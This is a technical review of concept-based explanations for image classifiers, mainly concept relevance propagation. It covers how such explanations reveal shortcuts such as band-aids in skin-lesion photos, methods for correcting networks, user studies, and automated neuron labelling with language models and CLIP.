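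Across 160 random images, the score for an ordinary mole rose the most on average and the score for melanoma fell the most. The relevance of channel 248 and two other band-aid channels also rose. In a second experiment, the researchers took 25 photographs with band-aids and replaced the band-aid's activations with average activations for plain skin. The score for an ordinary mole fell, as did the relevance of the band-aid channels. Both experiments changed the predicted class in some images.

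These experiments are better evidence than the watermark test because they cover many images, change only the area of the band-aid and show opposite effects when it is added and removed. However, the inserted activations may have overwritten part of the lesion, and the experiments don't include a control that inserts some other object to show how much that matters.

The prediction for the photograph labelled "swimming trunk" depended much more on the suspicious channels than the prediction for the safe did. When Achtibat and colleagues ranked channels by their relevance on the man's bare skin and switched off the top 20 one by one, the network's confidence dropped quickly. They call this Clever Hans behaviour, which is debatable because people usually wear swimming trunks with a bare chest, so skin is reasonable evidence. The network would probably fail on a photograph of trunks on a shop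 shelf, but the experiment did not include one.

Another VGG-16 classified faces as male or female. For one correctly classified woman, the heatmap showed negative relevance around her collar. The most relevant channel there responded to shirt collars, not to the bright yellow of her clothes, as the heatmap alone might have suggested. This channel's reference examples often included ties as well as collars, and the network had learned to treat a collar as evidence against "female". In a second photograph, one of the male researchers wore a blonde hairpiece. The network classified him as female because channels for long hair and female-looking eyes outweighed the channels for beards. Both pictures were hand-picked, so they show that the network uses such stereotypes but not how often this leads to errors.

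### From a suspicious channel to a corrected network

Once a person has recognized a shortcut, somebody has to find the affected images and change the network. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combine these tasks in a cycle of four steps:

1. Find a suspicious feature, either by looking at the reference examples for each channel or with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a 2019 method that clusters the relevance scores of many predictions.
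2. Label the images that contain the feature, and locate it in each one.
3. Correct the network.
4. Test the corrected network on images with the feature added, and start again if other shortcuts remain.

The two search methods can find different shortcuts. One of the networks estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands, in which radiologists place a lead letter "L" to mark the side of the body. All hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, so the "L" looks larger beside a small child's hand, and its relative size indicates the child's age. CRP revealed a channel for the "L", but SpRAy found no corresponding cluster.

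For the second step, the top reference examples of the suspicious channel, or the images in a SpRAy cluster, serve as labelled examples of the shortcut. A linear classifier trained on them gives a direction $\mathbf{h}$ in the activations $\mathbf{a}$ of a layer, as in TCAV. LRP then starts at that layer from the element-wise product

$$\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{a} \circ \mathbf{h}$$

and runs back to the pixels. Setting a threshold on the resulting heatmap gives a mask of, for example, the band-aid. The software can use these masks to cut band-aids out of some photographs and paste them into others, which produces the test images for the last step.

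*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the labelling step so that a person can start from a few examples. It uses the first direction to score images that nobody has labelled as affected, adds those that contain the shortcut to the examples, and retrains the direction on the larger set.

Pahde and colleagues compared several corrections. Right for the right reasons (RRR) trains the network further with a penalty for responding to pixels inside the mask $\mathbf{M}$. In their version, the penalty is the cosine similarity between the mask and the size of the gradient:

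$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \frac{|\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f| \cdot \mathbf{M}}{\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{M} \rVert}.$$

If an image has two pixels with gradients of size 3 and 4, and the mask covers the second, the penalty is 4/5. CDEP applies the same idea to contribution scores instead of gradients. ClArC (class artifact compensation) changes hidden activations along the direction $\mathbf{h}$. Its projective version, P-ClArC, removes the shortcut from every image. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the shortcut to every image during further training so that it stops being informative.

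The table shows the results for band-aids on VGG-16, in percent. The researchers retrained only the network's last layers.

| Correction | Relevance on the band-aid | Accuracy with band-aids pasted in | Accuracy on original images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| RRR | 14.3 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CDEP | 23.7 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| P-ClArC | 41.9 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| A-ClArC | 42.8 | 73.1 | 78.4 |

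RRR removed more than two thirds of the relevance on the band-aid, but accuracy on the altered images rose by only about 3 points. Some of the remaining gap may be unavoidable because a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion.

A correction can also improve a network without lowering the share of relevance on the shortcut. In another test, the researchers added the words "Clever Hans" to some training images of one class, and an EfficientNet learned to rely on them. A-ClArC raised its accuracy on images with the words from 30.2 to 79.4 percent, yet the share of relevance on the words rose slightly, from 63.9 to 65.6 percent. A heatmap is therefore a poor way to check whether a correction has worked, and measuring accuracy on images with the shortcut added is much better.

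Pahde and colleagues also ran the cycle three times on the skin-lesion network, correcting first for skin-marker ink, then for band-aids and finally for rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network would not relearn those shortcuts. Relevance fell from 18 to 15 percent on the ink, from 46 to 16 percent on the band-aids and from 24 to 9 percent on the rulers, while accuracy on the original images stayed at about 80 percent.

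### Penalizing a direction

Masks are no use for a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a change in brightness. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore penalize the network's sensitivity to a direction in a hidden layer. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds this term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \big(\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}[\mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{a})] \cdot \mathbf{h}\big)^2.$$

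Here $\mathbf{f}$ contains the class scores, and $\mathbf{m}$ selects the classes to correct. For one class, the term is the square of the TCAV sensitivity.

In the earlier example with two channels, the activations were (5, 5), the logit was $2a_1 - a_2 = 5$, and the direction (0.8, 0.6) had an amount of 7 and a sensitivity of 1. If images without the shortcut contain 2 units of the direction on average, P-ClArC subtracts 5 units, which changes the activations to (1, 2) and the logit to 0. RR-ClArC instead leaves the activations alone and changes the weights above them. The penalty is 1 at first, and weights of 1.5 and −2 would reduce it to 0. The layers below those weights must stay frozen during training, because otherwise the shortcut could move to a different direction.

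Both methods depend on finding the right direction, and a linear classifier's direction can include unrelated channels, as in the earlier example with stripes and lighting. Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between each channel's activation and the label $t$, which is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if not:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_{\mathbf{x}, t} (\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x}) - \bar{\mathbf{a}})(t - \bar{t}).$$

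A channel that responds only to lighting gets a weight of about zero, provided the lighting is unrelated to the shortcut. To check the directions, the researchers added artificial shortcuts to images and measured the average change in activations. On VGG-16, the cosine similarity between this change and the direction was above 0.9 for the covariance method and below 0.6 for linear classifiers. For these artificial shortcuts, the heatmaps for both kinds of direction highlighted the right parts of the image, so the difference was not visible in them.

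They tested the corrections on four shortcuts. They created three by brightening X-rays of one age group, hiding a message in the last bits of the pixel values of skin photographs, and adding a timestamp to photographs of tench, a fish. The fourth was already in photographs of celebrities, where people with collars were rarely blonde, so the network used a collar as evidence against blonde hair. The table gives VGG-16's percentage accuracy on images with the shortcut.

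| Correction | X-rays, brightness | Skin, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | Hair colour, collar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.8 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 82.8 |
| RRR | 49.8 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 77.4 | 49.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 69.0 | 49.5 | 60.9 | 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 92.6 |

RR-ClArC had the best or joint best accuracy here and on a ResNet and an EfficientNet, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 6 points in several cases. P-ClArC was riskier, cutting accuracy on clean images from 84.2 to 19.7 percent on the EfficientNet for skin lesions.

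### Correcting only some classes or images

RR-ClArC can also avoid the problem with the puma and the spider web. The timestamp is a shortcut for "tench", but similar glowing digits are good evidence for "digital clock". When Dreyer and colleagues corrected the network with P-ClArC or A-ClArC, accuracy fell for classes that use similar features, but those classes kept their accuracy when RRR or RR-ClArC was applied to "tench" alone.

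P-ClArC cannot treat classes separately in this way, because it changes the activations before the network has computed any class scores. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) solves this by first letting the network make an ordinary prediction. If that prediction meets a condition, the software removes the shortcut's direction from the activations and runs the upper layers again. Otherwise, it keeps the first prediction.

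The simplest condition for applying a correction is the predicted class. Suppose a network has learned to recognize horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing stripes from every image would make zebras hard to recognize, so the software removes them only after the network has predicted "horse". The software can also apply the correction when a classifier detects the artifact in the image, when the artifact is highly relevant to the prediction, or when the prediction belongs to an undesirable PCX cluster. Or a human expert can decide case by case.

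Bareeva and colleagues tested the first two conditions, predicted class and presence of the artifact, on computer-generated birds and on skin lesions. They report that conditional suppression did less damage than suppression in every image, while the networks still relied little on the artifacts. Some damage is hard to avoid because the directions are imprecise. For light reflections in skin photographs, the direction estimated in a ResNet-18 from ordinary training data had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the actual change in activations. Even with matched pairs of images, with and without a reflection, the similarity was only 0.62.

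### The 2026 reproducibility study

In these studies, the researchers tested their own methods, mostly with plenty of data. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under harder conditions, with few images and very strong shortcuts. They used five datasets, each with two classes:

| Dataset | What the network should use | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
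| Smiling | Whether a face is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Cell layers around an egg cell | Size of the follicle |

For every dataset except Follicles, the researchers made two versions with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version of Squares, for example, 98 percent of one class had a bright background and 98 percent of the other had a dark one. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between bright and dark backgrounds, while 98 percent of the other class had the same background. The rare combinations of class and shortcut therefore had only 8 training images and 2 validation images each. The researchers left Follicles, a real medical dataset of 1,507 images, unchanged.

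Ordinary accuracy hides the problem, because a network that looks only at the background would be 98 percent accurate on data like the symmetric training set. Delzer and Bender therefore split the test images into four groups by class and shortcut and averaged the four accuracies. The background-only network would score 100 percent on two groups and 0 percent on the other two, for an average of 50 percent.

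They included P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, both followed by further training, and three other methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with the same number of images from each group.
- Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does worst.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change each picture slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If only the watermark is different, for example, the new picture joins the training data with its old label.

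The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 over the four groups. All the methods except CFKD received the true group of each image.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
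| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

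Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than the other two. One of these three came first in eight of the nine rows. The exception was the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where DFR did best and RR-ClArC and CFKD did not help. On Follicles, DFR came a close second, probably because it had 93 images per group instead of 8.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to DFR, whose inventors recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen. Here it had to reuse training images, most of which the networks already classified perfectly, so there was little error left to learn from. The comparison also favored CFKD. A human expert would normally judge its generated pictures, four for every original, but the study used a second network trained on balanced data, a kind of data that no other method received. Bender also helped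 to develop CFKD, so others need to confirm its first place.

The success of these methods is only indirect evidence for CRP, because CFKD uses generated images and both ClArC methods compute their directions from labels and activations. Relevance scores were used only in the second part of the study, where the researchers pretended not to know which images contained the shortcut.

### Labels from relevance scores

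In the second part, Delzer and Bender computed CRP scores for all training and validation images, clustered them with SpRAy and used the clusters as group labels. On Squares, the labels were almost perfect. For four of the nine dataset versions, including both versions of Blond, they could not get usable labels. On the symmetric version of Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy put into one of the rare groups belonged there.

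Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots of the scores. They also had to try many layers and settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters.

SpRAy sometimes found unplanned shortcuts. In Camelyon17, it separated out images with a black bar along one side, which happened to appear in only one class. In Blond, it grouped faces by background colour. An auditor might welcome these discoveries, but they drew attention away from the much more common shortcut that the researchers had built in.

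Errors in the labels affected the two ClArC methods very differently. P-ClArC still improved the network on all five datasets with usable labels. RR-ClArC fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent on Follicles, which is worse than no correction. But it rose from 79.6 to 86.8 percent on the symmetric version of Squares, with labels that were very slightly worse.

Such swings come mostly from how the researchers chose the final settings. They picked whichever version of a method did best on the validation images, and with two images in a rare group, a single image changes the average by 12.5 points. For the asymmetric version of Blond, they therefore applied P-ClArC in the first layer, although the sixth would have done better on the test images. RR-ClArC suffered most because it has many settings and is very sensitive to them. The precise ranking of the methods is therefore uncertain, especially as the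 study used only one type of network and one intended shortcut per dataset.

### Shortcuts that a search can miss

A person using CRP has to recognize a shortcut when it appears in the reference examples. Band-aids were easy to recognize, but the message that Dreyer and colleagues hid in the pixel values is hardly visible, so reference examples with and without it would look the same. The relevance from this shortcut spread over the background, so a viewer would probably suspect the background itself. The participants in Achtibat and colleagues' user study knew they were looking for a black border, but someone auditing a new network would not have that hint.

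Shortcuts that involve many channels are also easy to overlook. Suppose a shortcut accounts for 10 percent of the relevance in a layer of 512 channels, spread evenly over 50 of them. Each of the 50 then has 0.2 percent, about the average for the layer, and none would appear among the top ten. Ranking channels within a region helps if the heatmap shows where to look, as it did for the watermark. It doesn't help with a change in brightness or a colour cast, which covers the whole image. Searching for relevant directions instead of channels might combine the channels into one direction, but somebody still has to recognize what that direction represents.

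Recognizing the feature may not be enough either. A letter "L" in the corner of an X-ray doesn't suggest a child's age, so a person who sees it in the reference examples could reasonably dismiss it as harmless. To understand the shortcut, they also need to know that somebody rescaled the images.

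## What people understand, and how concepts are named

A CRP explanation consists of maps, scores and example pictures, which people have to interpret. Accurate scores are of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from them. In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people interpret these explanations correctly, with 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

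### The black-border study

The researchers trained two VGG-16 networks on photographs. For the first network, they put a thick black border on photographs from only 30 classes, which made it a useful shortcut. For the second, they put it on every photograph, so it could not help identify the class. All the test photographs had the border. Cropping it off lowered the class logit by 31 percent on average for the first network and by 0.3 percent for the second, so every question in the study had a known answer.

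Each participant saw explanations from only one of five methods, with 25 people per method. For each of 14 explanations, seven from each network, they decided whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations. The table gives the results in percent. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50. SHAP covers regions of an image in many combinations to estimate how much each region contributed to the prediction.

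| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |
| LRP | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| SHAP | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| CRP | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |

CRP's lead of 17 points over Grad-CAM is about 3.6 times its standard error. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would be significant. If they decided this after seeing some of the results, the reported p-values are too small, but such a large lead is still unlikely to be due to chance. They also analysed only the answers of people who finished. This may have helped CRP if its longer explanations made careless participants more likely to give up.

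With CRP, people recognized the shortcut in 89 percent of the cases where the network used it, but they also blamed the border in 27 percent of the cases where it had no effect. With Grad-CAM, these figures were 75 and 47 percent. With every method, people wrongly blamed the border more often than they missed its effect, perhaps because being asked about it made it seem suspicious. Some heatmaps also showed a lot of relevance on the border for the network that did not use it, which may have misled people.

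The ratings were a poor guide to understanding. People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although they were practically guessing. CRP had the lowest clarity rating, but it differed from Grad-CAM by well within the standard errors. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed some participants.

The main problem with the comparison is that the CRP group received more information than the others. The other groups saw one heatmap per photograph. The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels of a late layer, each with a conditional map, a masked copy of the photograph, masked reference examples and a text label. The labels came from MILAN, a captioning network trained on human-written descriptions of sets of example images. The researchers, who knew about the border, then refined the labels where they thought it necessary. If a label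 mentioned a dark frame, a participant could have answered correctly without looking at the maps.

The study therefore supports the combination of maps, examples and labels, but does not establish how much the conditional maps contributed. Two more groups, one with only the labels and one with everything except the labels, would have helped separate the effects. The most informative comparison is with LRP, because CRP starts from the same relevance scores. Accuracy was 24 points higher with the combination than with the plain LRP heatmap, so people benefited from something the heatmap left out.

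All the participants also knew which artifact to look for, so the task was easier than a real audit. Achtibat and colleagues mention this as a limitation, along with the participants' varying levels of training.

A later study, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), also measured how accurately people could predict a model's output, in this case a text classifier's, from concept explanations. It used beer reviews and news articles, the two tasks people had found hardest without explanations. With the paper's own method, ECO-Concept, people were right 98 percent of the time for beer reviews and 87 percent for news articles, compared with 83 and 78 percent with an older concept method. They were also more confident with ECO-Concept. This supports the general idea that concepts help people predict what a model does, but the study did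 not include CRP.

### Concepts that are hard to read

Achtibat and colleagues also published three explanations that they had trouble understanding themselves. The first was for VGG-16's recognition of a lamp shade. Two of the five most relevant channels seemed to respond to a brushy texture and warm colours, another perhaps to the texture of the shade's lower edge, and another to the edge itself. The conditional maps did not clearly pick out either the shade or its edge, so they could not resolve the uncertainty.

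In an image of a koala, four of the five channels were relevant on the face. Three of them could have been responding to the fur, the eye or both. The reference examples for the fifth channel shared a tapered shape, but its connection to a koala was unclear.

In the third case, a ResNet-34 bird classifier had identified a gray catbird. Two channels clearly responded to gray. A third channel's reference examples included gray birds, but many of the birds also had long, straight beaks, so the channel may have been detecting straight lines. The last two may have responded to particular kinds of heads.

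The problems have different causes. Every reference example for the catbird's channels was a bird, so examples from a wider collection of images would probably make those channels easier to interpret. For the lamp shade, the researchers suggest looking at the lower-level channels that feed into the unclear ones. Neither remedy will help if a channel responds to a pattern that people have no concept for.

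People can also recognize a pattern without being able to name it. In a survey about their FaCT model, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked people to rate how consistent 46 sets of images were, and told them that a concept can be visually clear even if it is hard to name. This is sensible, because such concepts would count as failures in a study that required names.

Even clear concepts take time to interpret. In the ablation test on VGG-16, it took 58 channels to account for 85 percent of the positive relevance in one layer. With eight reference examples per channel, a person would have to look at 464 pictures to understand most of one layer's contribution to one prediction. In practice, people look at only about five channels. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the interpretation.

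### Explanations written by a language model

Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, gave the output of CRP to GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images. Their system takes the five most relevant channels for a prediction by VGG-16 and works in three steps:

1. The language model sees a channel's reference examples, with heatmaps that mark the relevant parts, and names the pattern they share. The instructions add that a convolutional filter must be able to recognize the pattern.
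2. The model receives the original photograph, the predicted class, the channel's conditional map, its relevance and the new label. It explains how the label fits the highlighted area and how that relates to the class.
3. The model combines the five explanations into a short summary. It no longer sees any images, and the instructions forbid it to add information.

One example was a photograph of a lizard that VGG-16 classified as an American chameleon. The reference examples for one channel showed cassette reels and the entrances of birdhouses, which the language model described as circular holes with a distinct rim. The conditional map highlighted the lizard's eye, so the second step produced the explanation that the channel had responded to the eye's round shape. This is plausible, and a person might have taken some time to think of it.

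The summary of the same example is less reliable. It attributes 40.62 percent of the influence to "lizards" and smaller shares to the other four concepts. The five numbers add up to exactly 100, so they must be shares of the five selected channels' total relevance, which leaves out the hundreds of other channels in the layer. A reader who does not know this will probably think the five concepts account for the whole prediction, especially because the summary ends with the claim that together they explain it.

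The rules for the second step can also hide mistakes in the first. If the labelled concept is missing from the photograph, the language model is supposed to check whether it often occurs together with what the map highlights. For a camel standing on grass and a channel labelled "sand", the instructions recommend reporting that the network recognized sand, because camels are often on sand. That may be right, but the label could also be wrong, and the channel could respond to some texture that sand and grass share. A mismatch between the label and the photograph is one of the few signs of a bad label, but under this rule the language model can attribute it to concepts that often occur together.

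If the language model finds no connection, its instructions are to conclude that the concept is irrelevant to the prediction. This contradicts CRP, which selected the channel because it was relevant. It would be safer to conclude that the label or the map should be rechecked.

Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to judge the explanations for eight random ImageNet photographs. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

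| Statement | Most relevant concept | Second to fifth concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label describes a pattern shared by the examples | 94 | 70–77 |
| The description identifies the highlighted area | 85 | 52–58 |
| The account of the concept's presence is reasonable | 92 | 58–63 |
| The account is useful for understanding the prediction | 92 | 56–58 |

People rated the summaries as helpful in three quarters of their answers, but as more helpful than the separate descriptions in only a third. Kůr and colleagues conclude that localization is the main bottleneck. When people agreed with the label, the highlighted area and the account of the concept's presence, they also rated the explanation as useful 92 percent of the time.

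People mostly found the text reasonable, but this is weak evidence that it is accurate, because the study had no comparison group and did not ask anyone to predict what the network would do. The black-border study showed how far ratings and accuracy can diverge. A better test would repeat that study with LLEXICORP's text in place of the hand-refined labels.

### Searching a network with words

Someone who wants to know whether a network has any unit for watermarks needs to search all its units, rather than name five channels at a time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for searching them all at once. SemanticLens relies on the common space that CLIP and similar models use for images and text, in which a picture of a palm tree and the words "palm tree" have similar vectors.

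For each unit $k$, SemanticLens collects the 30 or so images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop them to the part that matters. The CLIP model $F$ turns each crop $x$ in this set $\mathcal{E}_k$ into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the unit:

$$\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} F(x).$$

To search for a text $t$, the software compares its vector with that of every unit. It subtracts the similarity to an empty phrase $t_0$, such as "an image of" with nothing after it, to remove the influence of the wording:

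$$a_k(t) = \cos\big(F(t), \boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k\big) - \cos\big(F(t_0), \boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k\big).$$

Labelling works the same way, except that the software scores a long list of words for each unit and keeps the one with the highest score. If no word scores above a threshold, the unit remains unlabelled.

A search for "person" in a ResNet-50 found one unit for hijabs and another for dark skin. CRP showed that the dark-skin unit was relevant for the class "steel drum". Other searches found units for watermarks and bioluminescence. In the last block, over a hundred of the 2,048 units had labels related to dogs, but none matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. The network might still recognize these breeds, because several units could encode a breed together.

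Averaging can give a unit the wrong name when the unit has several meanings. Suppose half of a unit's examples show clocks, with the vector (1, 0), and half show cauliflowers, with the vector (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of 0.71 to each. A word whose vector points halfway between them would have a similarity of 1 and be chosen, although none of the examples shows it.

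SemanticLens also labels a unit using the images that activate it most, but scores its role in a prediction using CRP, so the label may not match the role. Channel 350 of VGG-16 responded most strongly to brightly coloured vehicles but was most relevant for reptiles. An automatic system that uses activation-based examples could label it "vehicle" and then report that vehicles helped the network recognize an alligator. Using the examples with the highest relevance for the class in question would avoid this, but each unit might then need several labels.

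### Audits with lists of concepts

A user can turn the search into an audit by listing the concepts a network should and should not use for a class. For "ox", Dreyer and colleagues listed valid concepts such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and spurious ones such as palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. SemanticLens gives every unit two scores, one for its best match on each list, and CRP measures how relevant the unit is. A person can then inspect the units that match neither list, which is an important advantage over TCAV.

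The audit of the ResNet-50 found relevant units for palm trees, carts and Indian people. To test whether they mattered, the researchers generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. A real photograph of an ox had a higher "ox" logit than a generated picture more than 98 percent of the time when the picture contained one spurious concept, and 91 percent of the time when it contained all three. "Ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures with all three concepts. So the network used the background, though it could usually still distinguish it from an ox.

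Dreyer and colleagues then audited 26 other classes and found relevant units for spurious or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". The test is very strict, because the audit plots show each unit's highest relevance on any test image, so a single unusual photograph can be enough to flag a class. Snow is also a reasonable clue that an object is a shovel. The generated pictures of farms without oxen are stronger evidence, because they show how the network responds when only the clue is present.

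The medical audit used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions to examine a VGG-16 trained to separate melanoma from other lesions. The valid concepts came from the ABCDE rule, which tells doctors to look at a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. SemanticLens found units for several of these signs, as well as for rulers, band-aids and reddish skin. According to CRP, the network used red skin and band-aids as strong evidence against melanoma.

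The researchers removed the 40 units, out of 512, whose labels matched an artifact. This slightly improved accuracy on clean images but hardly reduced the network's sensitivity to the artifacts. Adding a red tint still cut accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20 percent. Retraining on images with artifacts pasted in worked much better. The labels correctly identified the problem, but not every unit that contributed to it. An audit can therefore show that a network uses a shortcut, but the network may still depend on one after every unit with a suspicious label is removed.

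### When a label says too much

A label such as "palm tree" sounds like a definite finding, whatever its score. In one analysis, Dreyer and colleagues accepted any label that scored at least 0.025 above the empty phrase, so "palm tree" would be accepted for a unit with a similarity of 0.23 to that label and 0.20 to the empty phrase. Their paper also describes neuron 179 in the last block as detecting long-furred animals on green grass, and later gives the same number for a neuron that detects Indian people. One of these may be a misprint, but the labels sound equally convincing, and only the example images could show which is right.

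Dreyer and colleagues measured the quality of the labels by generating pictures of every concept on a list. A label scores 1 if pictures of its concept activate the unit more than pictures of any other concept, and 0 if they activate it least. The table shows the average scores for the last layer of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, in that order. INVERT, an older method, compares a unit's activations with images labelled by people. CLIP-Dissect makes the same comparison using labels from CLIP.

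| Method | Object parts | Mixed concepts | ImageNet classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | 0.13 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.18 |
| INVERT | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.70 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| SemanticLens | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.64 |

SemanticLens is clearly better than random labels but not consistently better than other methods. It did well on object parts, probably because cropping removes the rest of the object. In the first block of the ResNet-50, it scored only 0.53 for mixed concepts, compared with 0.51 for random labels. Automatic labels for early layers are therefore of little use, at least with a vocabulary like this one.

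A label can score highly even if it is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a neuron that responds to pets. They test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
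| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". Researchers use it when they ask people whether a label fits the top examples, and the LLEXICORP study asked its volunteers this kind of question. The second measure cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog". The SemanticLens test has a similar weakness, because pictures of dogs would activate a pet neuron strongly and earn the label "dog" a high score. Of the three measures, only overlap singles out the right label. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

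Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general checks. One deletes half of a concept's labels at random, as if the concept were too narrow, and the other adds false ones, as if it were too broad. A good measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The researchers also recommend testing a label on images other than those that produced it.

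How good current labels look depends heavily on the choice of measure. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a label for a neuron, generates five pictures of it and measures how strongly they activate the neuron. The language model then uses the result to propose a better label. After ten rounds, it also proposes a more general one. For one neuron, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the model then suggested "physical exercise". On average, a quarter of the final concepts were missing from the fixed vocabulary that the method starts with.

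For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels scored 0.97 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a neuron separates pictures of the concept from other pictures, but that measure failed the two checks. The correlation between a neuron's activation and how well each image matched the label was only 0.08, though this was higher than the 0.03 to 0.07 for the three rival methods. Another model judged the match, and its errors may partly explain the low correlation. Even so, a user who knows the best available label can predict very little about how strongly the neuron will respond to an arbitrary image.

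People can also check a label against the maps. The survey instructions by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues include a set of images in which black at first looks like the shared concept. If it were, the maps would highlight all of the black area, but they highlight only part of it. A person can apply the same reasoning to a CRP label by asking whether the map also marks everything else in the reference examples that fits the word.

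Another approach starts with words and looks for them in the network. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates a list of visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and uses a segmentation model to find them in photographs. It calculates a direction for each attribute from these image segments and combines it with LRP to map where the attribute mattered. It also checks how well each direction matches new examples of its attribute and whether the direction raises the class logit. Each concept has a clear name from the start, and Elisha and colleagues report that people found the explanations easier to interpret. But ConEx keeps only attributes that occur often and cover enough of the object itself, so it is likely to miss background features, such as a palm tree behind an ox.

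Software can at least help decide which units deserve a person's time. Dreyer and colleagues score a unit's clarity by the average similarity between the CLIP vectors of its examples:

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j).$$

The clarity score and two related scores, for similarity between units and for multiple meanings, had correlations above 0.74 with the judgments of more than 218 people on Mechanical Turk. A user could rely on automatic labels for units with high clarity and look at the pictures for the others. The score would fail for patterns that the network relies on but CLIP does not, such as the triangles in toy windmills and dogs' ears.
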